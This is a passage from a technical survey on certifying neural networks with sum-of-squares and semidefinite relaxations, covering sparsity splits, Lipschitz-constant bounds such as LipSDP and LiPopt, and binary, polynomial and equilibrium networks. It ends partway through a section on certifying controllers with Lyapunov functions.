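The number of neurons in a single hidden layer affects the number of matrices but not their size. A controller with two inputs is therefore a good candidate for order 2, while an image classifier is not. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Lipschitz constants, and their alternative uses order 1 for the few constraints that link many variables.

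### Grouping the monomials

Term sparsity can split the matrix of a single clique further. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a monomial, and these monomials are the vertices of a graph. An edge joins two monomials if their product appears in f or in a constraint, or if all the exponents in the product are even. TSSOS gives each connected group of monomials its own matrix. Chordal-TSSOS instead adds edges until the graph is chordal and uses one matrix per clique, which gives smaller matrices. The products within these matrices may include new monomials. Adding them to the list of products that create edges and rebuilding the graph gives larger matrices and a bound at least as good, and the user can stop after any round. CS-TSSOS first groups the variables and then applies this procedure within each group.

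In the earlier example f = −(1 − x²)(1 − y²) on a square, the order-2 rows 1, x, y, x², xy and y² fall into the groups {1, x², y²}, {x}, {y} and {xy}. This split does not weaken the bound, because changing the sign of x or y leaves f and the constraints unchanged. Averaging a certificate over these sign changes removes every term with an odd exponent. The certificate for the bound 1/8 already has this form.

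ReLU networks lack this symmetry, because the constraint x ≥ 0 changes when x changes sign. For one neuron with pre-activation v and output x, the matrix has rows for 1, v, x, v², vx and x². TSSOS joins the monomial 1 to all the others, so it does not split the matrix. In its first round, Chordal-TSSOS splits the matrix into the blocks {1, v, x}, {1, v², x²} and {1, vx}. The resulting bounds are valid, but the certificate can no longer use a square such as (x − x²)², which combines a variable with its own square.

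### Experiments on deep, narrow networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested CS-TSSOS on networks with random Gaussian weights, using the solver MOSEK. They compared it with DeepSDP and with NNPsatz, their own earlier method, which does not use sparsity. The multipliers in their certificates had either the lowest possible degree, usually 0, or degree 2. To compare speed, they enlarged each network until a program took more than 1,000 seconds.

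With two neurons per layer, the lowest-degree version handled more layers than DeepSDP or NNPsatz for ReLU networks, and more layers than NNPsatz for sigmoid and tanh networks. With eight ReLU neurons per layer, DeepSDP was competitive on shallow networks but slowed more as layers were added, and the degree-2 version scaled poorly. In a third test, which varied the number of neurons per layer in 100-layer networks, NNPsatz exceeded the time limit for ReLU networks after two neurons per layer, and the sparse method scaled better than DeepSDP.

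On a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons, degree-2 multipliers gave nearly optimal bounds on the two outputs. These bounds took longer to compute than DeepSDP's but were much tighter. Newton and Papachristodoulou say the lowest-degree version would have given the same bounds as DeepSDP, which fits with the fact that splitting doesn't loosen the bounds at order 1.

DeepSDP could not handle the sigmoid and tanh networks in the accuracy tests, so the sparse method was compared with interval arithmetic on those. The sigmoid network had ten layers of 50 neurons, and the tanh network had twelve layers of five. The sparse method gave much tighter bounds on both, but this is weak evidence because interval arithmetic is very loose and the sigmoid network's output was close to a single point. The tests also included no linear relaxation and no trained network. They support using order 2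 on deep networks with a few neurons per layer, but do not show that it works on wide ones.

### Order 2 on chosen subsets

For wide layers, a verifier can still use the sublevel hierarchy of Chen and colleagues, which applies the order-2 relaxation only to small subsets of the variables. The level is the number of variables in each subset, and the depth is the number of subsets for each constraint. No known rule selects the best subsets. In a comparison on two maximum-cut problems, choosing subsets at random gave the best bound in four of eight settings, more often than any of the seven other rules tested.

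Their robustness tests used random networks with one hidden layer and as many neurons as inputs. At level 8, each subset contained one neuron and seven inputs. The table shows some of the results, where ε is the allowed change in each input. The best known value is either the true maximum or a lower bound on it.

| Inputs and neurons | ε | Best known value | Order-1 bound | Level-8 bound | Time at order 1 | Time at level 8 |
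|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 0.01 s | 1.8 s |
| 20 | 10 | 9.24 | 16.48 | 15.48 | 0.6 s | 67 s |
| 50 | 10 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 69.92 | 82 s | 333 s |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.8 s | 46 s |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.614 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 106 s | 206 s |

The method closed 87.5% of the gap for the smallest network, but with 50 neurons it closed only 8% for large input changes and 2% for small ones. This is probably because each neuron's pre-activation depends on all 50 inputs, while a subset contains only seven. On a sparse maximum-cut problem with 800 variables, by contrast, level 8 lowered the bound from 629.2 to 564.6, close to the best known cut of 564.

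A better bound could not have changed the verdict in any of the 20 robustness tests, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it would in other cases. In 19 of them the best known value was positive, so no valid bound could have been negative, and in the other the order-1 bound was already negative.

### Squaring the variables

The squared-variable method of Mai and colleagues does not rely on sparsity, but it needs nonnegative variables. ReLU outputs are already nonnegative, and subtracting each input's lower bound makes the inputs nonnegative too.

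Writing each variable zᵢ as aᵢ² makes all the polynomials even in every aᵢ, which gives them the sign symmetry that ReLU networks lack. For quadratic problems without an extra multiplier, the main matrix then splits into one large block with rows 1, a₁², …, aₙ², which is the order-1 matrix in the original variables, and many single-row blocks, such as aᵢaⱼ. Each aᵢaⱼ block adds a nonnegative multiple of (aᵢaⱼ)² = zᵢzⱼ to the certificate, much as in the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

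Let k be the power of the multiplier 1 + ‖a‖², and let s be the largest matrix size allowed. Mai and colleagues cover the rows with overlapping groups of at most s monomials and give each group its own matrix. For any fixed s, the bounds converge to the true maximum as k grows. With s = 1, the search is a linear program but can be numerically unreliable. On a small minimisation problem whose lower bounds settle at 3, the computed bound for s = 1 reached 2.74 at k = 14, then fell to 0.58 at k = 18. Raising k does not always help for moderate s either. With s = 4, the bound was 3.00 at k = 2 but 1.50 at k = 4.

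On one of their 20-variable problems, the largest matrix had 20 rows instead of the 231 in the standard order-2 relaxation, and the lower bound on the minimum improved from −0.351 to −0.266. A version that also uses correlative sparsity took at most 19 seconds on problems with up to 1,000 variables, and gave better bounds than the standard sparse relaxation, which took about 56,360 seconds. For robustness certification of multi-layer networks, Mai and colleagues report better bounds than the standard hierarchy and running times several hundred times shorter. That comparison does not show how the method performs against linear relaxations. Their guarantee on the speed of convergence also does not apply here, because it requires a feasible set with an interior and the ReLU equations leave the set without one.

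### Choosing a split

The size of the largest clique largely determines which method to use, and it is easy to compute before building any program. At order 1, splitting is worthwhile only if it saves time, so it suits deep networks whose cliques overlap little. At order 2, splitting means that the practical limit of about 30 variables applies to each clique, which allows about 15 neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, or about 29 inputs with one hidden layer. Some binary networks with few connections per neuron also fit this limit. For wider layers, order 2 on subsets and the squared-variable method are worth trying if the order-1 bound is only slightly too high.

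The order-1 bound is a useful reference because it does not depend on the split. If a split order-2 program barely improves on it, either order 2 is weak for this network or the split has removed most of the benefit of order 2. To tell which, a verifier can merge two neighbouring cliques and solve again for a few test inputs. For term sparsity, the equivalent test is to run another round. If either test lowers the bound by an amount comparable to the margin needed for a proof, the split loses too much accuracy.

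## Bounding how fast the output can change

The relaxations in the earlier sections certify one input at a time, so every new image requires solving a new optimisation program. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the specification f can change anywhere in a region. With such a bound, a verifier can check another image in the region by running the network on it once. The guarantee for each image is usually weaker, because the bound must allow for the steepest slope in the whole region.

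### From a score margin to a certified radius

As before, f is the wrong label's score minus the right label's. We measure a change to the input by the largest change in any coordinate (the max norm). A number L is a Lipschitz bound for f on a region if

|f(u) − f(ū)| ≤ L · max |uᵢ − ūᵢ|

for all u and ū in the region. If the right label leads by some margin at ū, then f stays negative as long as every coordinate changes by less than margin/L. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 10, the certified radius is 0.15, provided the changed input stays inside the region.

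Chen and colleagues tried this on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Swapping two labels only changes the sign of f, so the ten labels need 45 bounds, one for each pair. They computed the bounds over the box in which every pixel lies between −2 and 2, which contains all the images and leaves room to change them. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. An image whose correct label scores more than 1.023 above every other label is therefore still classified correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.1.

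These 45 Lipschitz bounds certified 98.8% of the 10,000 test images for changes of 0.01, 90.2% for changes of 0.05 and 67.6% for changes of 0.1. The classifier appears to be the gradient-trained one on which Raghunathan and colleagues certified 80% of images at 0.1 by solving an order-1 program for each image. Each image took them 25 minutes, so 10,000 images would take about 174 days. Each Lipschitz bound took up to 5.7 hours, so all 45 would take at most about 11 days, although the two groups used different machines.

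### The Lipschitz constant as a polynomial problem

Finding the smallest valid L, called the Lipschitz constant, means finding the steepest slope of f. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its pre-activation v. Chen and colleagues describe this slope, here called d, by

d(d − 1) = 0,  (d − ½)v ≥ 0.

The equation makes d either 0 or 1. The inequality then forces d = 1 when v > 0 and d = 0 when v < 0, and allows both values at v = 0.

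By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with m hidden layers is a product of weight matrices and slopes:

W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … WₘᵀDₘc.

Here Dₖ is the diagonal matrix of slopes in layer k, and c holds the weights that turn the last hidden layer into f. If every input can change by ε, the worst choice of signs changes a linear function by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This sum is the dual norm of the gradient. It equals the largest value of tᵀ(gradient) over vectors t whose entries satisfy tᵢ² ≤ 1, so adding t as a variable turns the whole question into a polynomial problem:

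maximise tᵀW₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … WₘᵀDₘc,

subject to the slope constraints for every neuron, the bounds on t and the inputs, and the usual ReLU constraints for every hidden layer except the last. The last layer's outputs are unnecessary because only its slopes appear. The objective has degree m + 1.

For the two-neuron network, f = max(u₁ + u₂, 0) + max(u₁ − u₂, 0), the objective is

t₁(d₁ + d₂) + t₂(d₁ − d₂).

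The gradient is (2, 0) when both neurons are active, and (1, 1) or (1, −1) when only one is. The absolute values of its entries add up to 2 in each case, so the Lipschitz constant is 2.

The link between d and v can make a large difference. Consider f = max(u − 1, 0) − max(−u − 1, 0), which is zero for u between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere. Its slope is d₁ + d₂, and the two neurons are never active together, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If d₁ and d₂ could each be any number from 0 to 1 regardless of the input, the maximum slope would be 2.

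### Why a non-smooth network needs a lemma

The chain rule can fail where a function has no derivative. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one function copies a number x into the pair (x, x) and a second returns the larger entry of a pair. Together they return x, so the slope is 1. The second function has no derivative when the two entries are equal. Someone might set its gradient to (0, 0) there, since such pairs are a negligible fraction of all pairs. But the first function produces only pairs with equal entries, so the chain rule would give a slope of 0 everywhere and a false Lipschitz bound of 0.

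Their lemma rules out this error for ReLU networks. If the slope at v = 0 can be either 0 or 1, integrating the chain-rule slope along any line segment gives the true change in f, whichever slopes one picks at the bends. The change is therefore at most L times the segment's length. The region has to be convex so that the segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

The lemma guarantees a valid bound, but not necessarily the smallest one. For example, max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) equals u, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But at u = 0 the encoding allows both slopes to be 1, so the polynomial problem has maximum 2. Merging opposite ReLUs before building the program avoids this.

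### Nearly sparse problems

In a network with one hidden layer, each slope constraint involves one neuron and all the inputs, so even the split order-2 relaxation is too large when there are 784 inputs. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the pre-activations as variables. Every constraint then involves only one or two variables, except the affine equations v = Wu + b.

Their relaxation has a six-row order-2 matrix for each pair {uᵢ, tᵢ} and each pair {dⱼ, vⱼ}, and one order-1 matrix for all the variables. For the MNIST classifier, the order-1 matrix has 2,569 rows. The relaxation imposes the affine equations only through two conditions for each neuron, L(v − Wu − b) = 0 and L((v − Wu − b)²) = 0, where L(·) again denotes a pseudo-moment. Chen and colleagues later classified this method as the special case of their sublevel hierarchy with subsets of size 2.

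They justify using only these averages by considering what happens as the order of the small matrices grows. If the solution came from a true distribution, a square with average zero would be zero almost everywhere, and the affine equations would hold. But the pairs share no variables, so each pair can have a true distribution even when no joint distribution exists. The two-neuron network with inputs between −1 and 1 shows the problem:

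| Pair | Its distribution |
|---|---|
| u₁, t₁ | Both 1 |
| u₂, t₂ | Both 1 or both −1, with equal probability |
| v₁, d₁ | (√2, 1) with probability 0.854, (−√2, 0) otherwise |
| v₂, d₂ | The same |

Every pair satisfies its own constraints exactly, so raising the order of the small matrices cannot exclude any pair. The order-1 matrix can be built from averages over the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) with equal weight, using the true pre-activations, t = u and d = ½ + v/(2√2). These averages agree with the table and satisfy the affine equations. The objective averages 1 + √2, about 2.414, so the method's bound is at least this large at every order, although the true constant is 2. The method is therefore a heuristic whose bounds are valid but may never converge to the true constant.

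### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers, the objective contains cubic terms such as t·d₁·d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are slopes in different layers. The order-1 matrix has no entries for these terms. One remedy is to add a variable for each product d₁d₂, but two layers of 100 neurons would need 10,000 of them.

Chen and colleagues instead add a small matrix for each cubic term, with rows for 1, t and d₁d₂. One of its entries is the missing average of t·d₁·d₂. The program also needs the identity (d₁d₂)² = d₁d₂, because nothing else limits that average. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 of these three-row matrices. They also describe a version with one larger matrix for each neuron in the second layer, so this network would need 10 matrices of 81 rows.

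### Comparison with linear programming

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) proposed an earlier method, LiPopt, in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*. It lets each slope be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the input. This covers smooth activation functions such as softplus, but loses the link between d and v. LiPopt uses Krivine's certificates, which combine products of the constraints by linear programming. The certificate's degree must be at least that of the objective, so a network with m hidden layers needs degree m + 1 or higher.

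On the two-neuron network, the lowest degree is already exact:

2 − t₁(d₁ + d₂) − t₂(d₁ − d₂) = (1 − t₁)d₁ + (1 − t₁)d₂ + (1 + t₂)(1 − d₁) + (1 − t₂)(1 − d₂).

So the linear method can give a tighter bound than the semidefinite heuristic on a small network. Adding these four products as constraints to the semidefinite program would make its bound exact too.

On larger, dense networks, the semidefinite method did better in experiments by Chen and colleagues. The first table is for a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, called (80, 80). A higher sparsity parameter means more connections. Each cell gives the bound and the solver time.

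| Sparsity | Semidefinite, order 2 | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | Out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (8.6 s) | 3.85 (21.0 s) | Out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | Out of memory | 1.86 |

The lower bound is the steepest slope found among 50,000 random points. At sparsity 80, the semidefinite bound is therefore at most 44% too high, and LiPopt's at most 152%.

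For the deeper (40, 40, 10) network, the semidefinite method used order-1 constraints and the small matrices for cubic terms. Degree 3 is the lowest that LiPopt can use for this network.

| Sparsity | Semidefinite, order 1 | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (3.8 s) | 0.29 (322 s) | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (7.8 hours) | 0.48 |
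| 60 | 1.82 (175 s) | 3.01 (7.9 s) | Out of memory | 0.61 |
| 80 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) | Out of memory | 0.62 |

Here the semidefinite method is slower than LiPopt at degree 3 but gives better bounds. LiPopt at degree 4 gives the best bounds when it fits in memory. At sparsity 80, even the better upper bound is more than three times the sampled slope, so depth makes the problem harder for both methods.

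Each row describes a single random network. Chen and colleagues call these constants global, but for numerical reasons they restricted the inputs to a ball of radius 10 around the origin, so the semidefinite bounds hold only there.

Averaged over ten random (80, 80) networks, the global bounds from the plain order-1 relaxation were nearly the same as those from the order-2 heuristic. Most of the advantage over LiPopt therefore seems to come from the order-1 matrix. On the MNIST classifier, though, the order-2 blocks lowered the bound for one label's score from 17.85 to 14.56, while the solver time rose from 48 minutes to 3.4 hours. Sampling gave a lower bound of 9.69. LiPopt ran out of memory on this classifier.

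The tighter bounds can certify many more inputs. On an (80, 80) network trained to separate points near two spheres, a single semidefinite bound certified 62% of a million random points against changes of 0.03, compared with 5% for LiPopt at degree 3.

LiPopt is better suited to networks with few connections. Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. LiPopt's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of one label's score was 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4. Their order-1 semidefinite relaxation gave 98.8, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gave 691.5. Sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2.

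### LipSDP and the Euclidean norm

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, measure changes by Euclidean length. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs directly and needs no derivatives. Let Δu, Δv, Δx and Δy be the differences in the inputs, pre-activations, hidden outputs and scores. A ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its pre-activation, so every neuron satisfies Δx(Δv − Δx) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ such that

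ρ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖² = (a sum of squares) + Σ 2λᵢ Δxᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δxᵢ),

with every λᵢ ≥ 0. This is an order-1 certificate in the differences, and it proves the Lipschitz bound L = √ρ.

For example, y = max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0) is the absolute value of u, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives √2 · √2 = 2. LipSDP finds the exact answer with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1:

Δu² − Δy² = (Δu − Δx₁ + Δx₂)² + 2Δx₁(Δu − Δx₁) + 2Δx₂(−Δu − Δx₂).

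A single Lipschitz bound L on the whole score vector covers every pair of labels. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the score vector, so the certified radius is margin/(√2 L). With a margin of 3 and L = 5, the radius is about 0.42.

Converting this to a bound for the max norm makes it much looser. If each of n inputs changes by up to ε, the Euclidean length of the change can be ε√n, so the bound must be multiplied by √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. In Latorre and colleagues' tests on networks with one hidden layer, the converted LipSDP bounds were too large to fit on the plots.

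LipSDP's bound also does not depend on the biases, since they cancel in the differences. The earlier example, max(u − 1, 0) − max(−u − 1, 0), has Lipschitz constant 1. Changing both biases to +1 gives a function with slope 2 between −1 and 1. LipSDP gives both functions the same bound, so that bound must be at least 2.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) restricts LipSDP to a region of inputs. The method first bounds the pre-activations over that region. It then fixes the slope of each ReLU neuron that is always inactive there at 0 and of each that is always active at 1, and narrows the slope ranges of smooth activations. In the example, the second neuron is always inactive for u between 0 and 2, so the bound falls to 1.

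### An invalid variant

The original LipSDP paper has three variants. One uses a separate multiplier for each neuron and another uses one multiplier per layer. The third, reported as the most accurate, also couples pairs of neurons by assuming that

(Δx₁ − Δx₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δx₁ − Δx₂)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. Suppose the pre-activations of two ReLUs move from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1). Then Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δx = (0, 1), and the left side is −1 · 1.5 = −1.5. The paper also gives a two-neuron tanh network with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, for which the coupled variant would certify any positive bound, however small. The slope constraint in DeepSDP is still valid because it compares two neurons at the same input.

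### Larger networks

With one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP took about 12 minutes on a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took about as long on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. But to do this, Fazlyab and colleagues had to split the network into five-layer pieces and multiply the bounds for each piece, which can make the overall bound much looser.

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the semidefinite constraint instead, which is possible because it links only neighbouring layers. Splitting the constraint leaves the bound unchanged, as expected from a chordal split at order 1. On random networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer, their method was much faster than LipSDP, especially beyond 20 layers. They also report tighter bounds from coupling nearby neurons, but according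 to a footnote added after publication, in general only the version without coupling certifies the Lipschitz constant.

More recent methods choose the multipliers one layer at a time instead of searching jointly for the best ones. The bound is still valid because any multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's condition give a valid bound. *ECLipsE* (2024) does this with two algorithms that are much faster than earlier methods and give comparable bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds slope ranges for a restricted region and proves that narrower ranges never make the best bound worse.

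Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms. EP-LipSDP rewrites the semidefinite program as an optimisation over eigenvalues. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), this keeps LipSDP's optimal bound, while ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight.

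These later methods make order-1 certificates faster to compute or more local without raising the degree. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound as ways to find the exact Lipschitz constant, which can take exponential time.

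## Certifying binary, polynomial and equilibrium networks, and controllers

Sum-of-squares certificates work for any model described by polynomial equations and inequalities, not only feed-forward ReLU networks. Binary, polynomial and equilibrium networks need different generators, which changes the relaxation order a verifier can feasibly use. Networks that control machines add a further difficulty because the claim must cover every future moment rather than a single output.

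### Binary networks

In a binary network every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden neuron outputs the sign of its pre-activation v, so its output x is −1 or 1. Such networks need little memory and run on small devices. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, encode the sign function as

x² − 1 = 0,  xv ≥ 0.

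At v = 0 the encoding allows both outputs, so a certificate has to cover both.

This encoding is weak at order 1. Suppose a hidden neuron has output x₁ and the next neuron computes x₂ = sign(x₁). Then x₂ = x₁, and the specification x₁ − x₂ is always 0. The best order-1 bound is √2, with the certificate

√2 − (x₁ − x₂) = (√2/4)(√2 − x₁ + x₂)² + (√2/2)x₁x₂,

after replacing x₁² and x₂² by 1. The usual linear relaxation gives 1. Yang and colleagues prove that every binary network with at least two hidden layers has some linear specification for which plain order 1 is worse than linear programming. Order 2 is never worse, but it is too large for networks with hundreds of neurons.

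Their remedy is to stay at order 1 and add products of constraints. Let N be the number of nonzero weights of a neuron and b its bias, so that v lies between −N + b and N + b. They replace xv ≥ 0 by two constraints,

(x + 1)v ≥ 0,  (x − 1)v ≥ 0,

and add two redundant ones, which they call tautologies:

(x + 1)(N + b − v) ≥ 0,  (1 − x)(N − b + v) ≥ 0.

The linear relaxation uses the inequality (N + b)(x + 1) ≥ 2v and its mirror image. The new constraints imply the first of these, because

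(N + b)(x + 1) − 2v = (x − 1)v + (x + 1)(N + b − v),

and the mirror image follows in the same way. The tightened order-1 bound is therefore never worse than the linear one. In the two-neuron example it only equals the linear bound of 1, but on larger networks the gain can be substantial. For a random network with 500 inputs and two fully connected hidden layers of 100 neurons, the tightened bound was 27.2, compared with 78.6 for plain order 1 and 77.9 for linear programming (with signs changed to make these upper bounds).

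The program also splits into smaller blocks. No constraint multiplies two different inputs together, so at order 1 each block needs only the first hidden layer and one other variable. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, this replaces one matrix of 1,785 rows with 1,284 blocks of at most 502 rows, without changing the bound.

Yang and colleagues tested two MNIST networks of this size on 100 images. About 34% of the weights are zero in network A and about 19% in network B. The table gives the number of images each method certified as robust and the average time per image. The mixed-integer solver, an exact method that searches over the signs of the neurons, had a limit of 600 seconds per image.

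| Network | Change per pixel, in grey levels out of 255 | Linear | Tightened order 1 | Mixed-integer | Time, order 1 | Time, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| A | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| A | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |
| B | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12 s | 2.2 s |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42 s | 221 s |
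| B | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139 s | 456 s |

Order 1 clearly beats linear programming, but the exact solver certified more images in every row. Yang and colleagues report an average speedup of 4.5 over the exact solver, but this figure needs some care because much of the solver's time went on images that order 1 could not certify. On the 21 images that order 1 certified at one grey level, the exact solver took 1.4 seconds on average and order 1 took 8.2 seconds. Order 1 was faster on the images it certified only for the largest changes.

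Order 1 compares better with the exact solver when a Euclidean ball limits the change, because the exact solver then also has to handle a quadratic constraint. At the largest radius tested, order 1 certified 13 images on network A and took 34 seconds per image, while the exact solver certified 6 within its time limit and took 556 seconds per image. On network B, the figures were 27 images and 63 seconds for order 1, and 23 images and 476 seconds for the exact solver.

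All these changes are small. The ReLU experiments described earlier allowed a change of 0.1 per pixel, which is about 25 grey levels.

### Polynomial networks

If every activation function is a power such as t², each score is a polynomial in the inputs. A verifier can then drop all the hidden variables, and the feasible set is the set of allowed inputs. But with squared activations, the degree doubles at every hidden layer, so three hidden layers give a specification of degree 8, which needs a relaxation of order 4 or higher. Keeping the hidden outputs as variables, with equations x = v², allows order 1 but makes the problem larger and may weaken the bound.

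With one hidden layer of squared activations, the specification is quadratic. Order 1 is then exact over any Euclidean ball, by a classical result called the S-lemma. For example, let

f(u) = u₁² + 4u₂² − 4,

so that the network gives the right label inside an ellipse around the origin. For inputs within distance r of the origin,

4r² − 4 − f = 3u₁² + 4(r² − u₁² − u₂²).

This proves f ≤ 4r² − 4, which is negative for every r below 1. The point (0, 1) lies on the ellipse, so the origin's robustness radius is exactly 1.

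Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute this radius without sums of squares. The radius is the distance from the test point ū to the decision boundary f = 0. At the nearest boundary point, the line back to ū is perpendicular to the boundary, so for some number λ

u − ū + λ∇f(u) = 0,  f(u) = 0.

In the example, the solutions are (±2, 0) and (0, ±1), and the nearest are at distance 1. For larger systems they use homotopy continuation, which starts from a polynomial system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the system of interest and follows each solution along the way. They prefer it because it finds all isolated complex solutions, so the nearest real one gives the exact radius, whereas a relaxation may give a loose bound. They also prove that each wrong label can be compared with the right one separately. Each comparison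 involves n + 1 equations for n inputs, however many labels there are.

The amount of computation depends on the number of complex solutions for a typical test point, called the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary. With n inputs, this degree is 2n for a typical quadratic boundary but 3(2ⁿ − 1) for a typical cubic one, which is 3,069 for 10 inputs and over three million for 20. Alexandr and colleagues found smaller degrees than for typical cubics in one special architecture, lightning self-attention, which simplifies the attention layers used in language models.

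The two approaches also fail differently. If the order is too low, a sum-of-squares certificate proves a radius that is smaller than necessary but still safe. If homotopy continuation misses the nearest solution, it computes a radius that is too large. Homotopy continuation also has difficulty with solutions that are not isolated. For example, if the boundary is a circle centred on the test point, every point on the circle solves the equations. This does not complicate the sum-of-squares certificate.

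The moment hierarchy can also help train polynomial networks. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Nie and Tang, 2025) fixes the weights and treats the coefficients of the activation functions as the unknowns. With two hidden layers and quadratic activations, there are six unknowns, including the error to be minimised, however wide the layers are. The order-3 relaxation solved every random test problem. With layers of 20 to 40 neurons, this took 5 to 8 seconds and recovered the coefficients to within about 0.002, despite noise in the data. The relaxation proves that the coefficients minimise the training error, but it does not certify robustness. The error is also computed by averaging the differences between outputs and targets before measuring their size, so mistakes on different examples can cancel.

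### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network has a single hidden layer that feeds back into itself. For an input u, its hidden output x is the solution of

x = max(Wx + Uu + b, 0),

and the scores are linear in x. To compute x, one usually starts from a guess and iterates until it stops changing. A verifier can ignore the iteration, because the equation has the usual ReLU encoding with v = Wx + Uu + b. The only difference is that x now appears in its own pre-activation.

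The equation may have no solution or several. With one neuron and W = 2, the equation x = max(2x + u, 0) has the solutions 0 and 1 when u = −1, and none when u = 1. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies networks trained so that, for some m > 0, xᵀ(I − W)x ≥ m‖x‖² for all x, which guarantees exactly one solution. This condition also bounds the hidden layer, because adding up the ReLU equations gives xᵀ(I − W)x = xᵀ(Uu + b), so ‖x‖ is at most ‖Uu + b‖/m.

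They build three order-1 programs from this encoding:

- **Robustness.** The specification is the same as for a feed-forward network. Each image needs nine programs of about 150 seconds.
- **Lipschitz constant.** Additional variables represent the slopes of the ReLUs and the gradient, which itself solves a linear equation because of the feedback. One program of about 1,500 seconds covers all images.
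- **Output ellipsoid.** The program looks for the smallest ellipsoid {y : ‖Qy + q‖ ≤ 1} that contains every possible score vector y. Its certificate writes 1 − ‖Qy + q‖² as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints, with Q and q among the unknowns. One program of about 500 seconds per image covers all nine wrong labels.

Chen and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 87 hidden neurons on 100 images. The robustness program has a matrix with 872 rows, and the Lipschitz program has one with 1,937. The last column of the table gives the share of images on which an attack failed. No sound method can certify a larger share.

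| Allowed change | Robustness | Lipschitz | Ellipsoid | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.01 per pixel | 99% | 24% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.05 per pixel | 24% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.1 per pixel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

At 0.05 per pixel, the attack failed on 82% of the images and the best program certified 24%, so about 58% are undecided. For the max norm, the new Lipschitz bound was about 109, compared with 824 from an earlier formula based on the weights. For the Euclidean norm, the two bounds were nearly equal, at 4.67 and 4.80.

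An equilibrium network has only one layer, so errors from the order-1 relaxation cannot build up across layers. That layer must still be small, because the solver MOSEK can handle only about 5,000 rows, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Controllers: from one step to all future steps

A network used as a controller takes the state z of a system, such as a robot's position and speed, and outputs an action π(z). The system then moves to a new state z⁺, and the cycle repeats. Small errors can accumulate over many steps, so bounding the network's output for one state is not enough to certify the controller.

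A Lyapunov function lets us prove a claim about all future steps by proving a claim about a single step. The function V is zero at the desired resting state and, everywhere else, is positive and decreases at each step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V grows with distance from the resting state and falls by at least ‖z‖² at each step, the state must converge to rest.

Take the one-dimensional system z⁺ = 2z + π(z), which doubles its distance from 0 at every step if π = 0. Let the controller be a network with two ReLUs,

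π(z) = −(3/2)max(z, 0) + (5/2)max(−z, 0).

With x = max(z, 0), the other ReLU output is x − z, so z⁺ = x − z/2. For V = z²,

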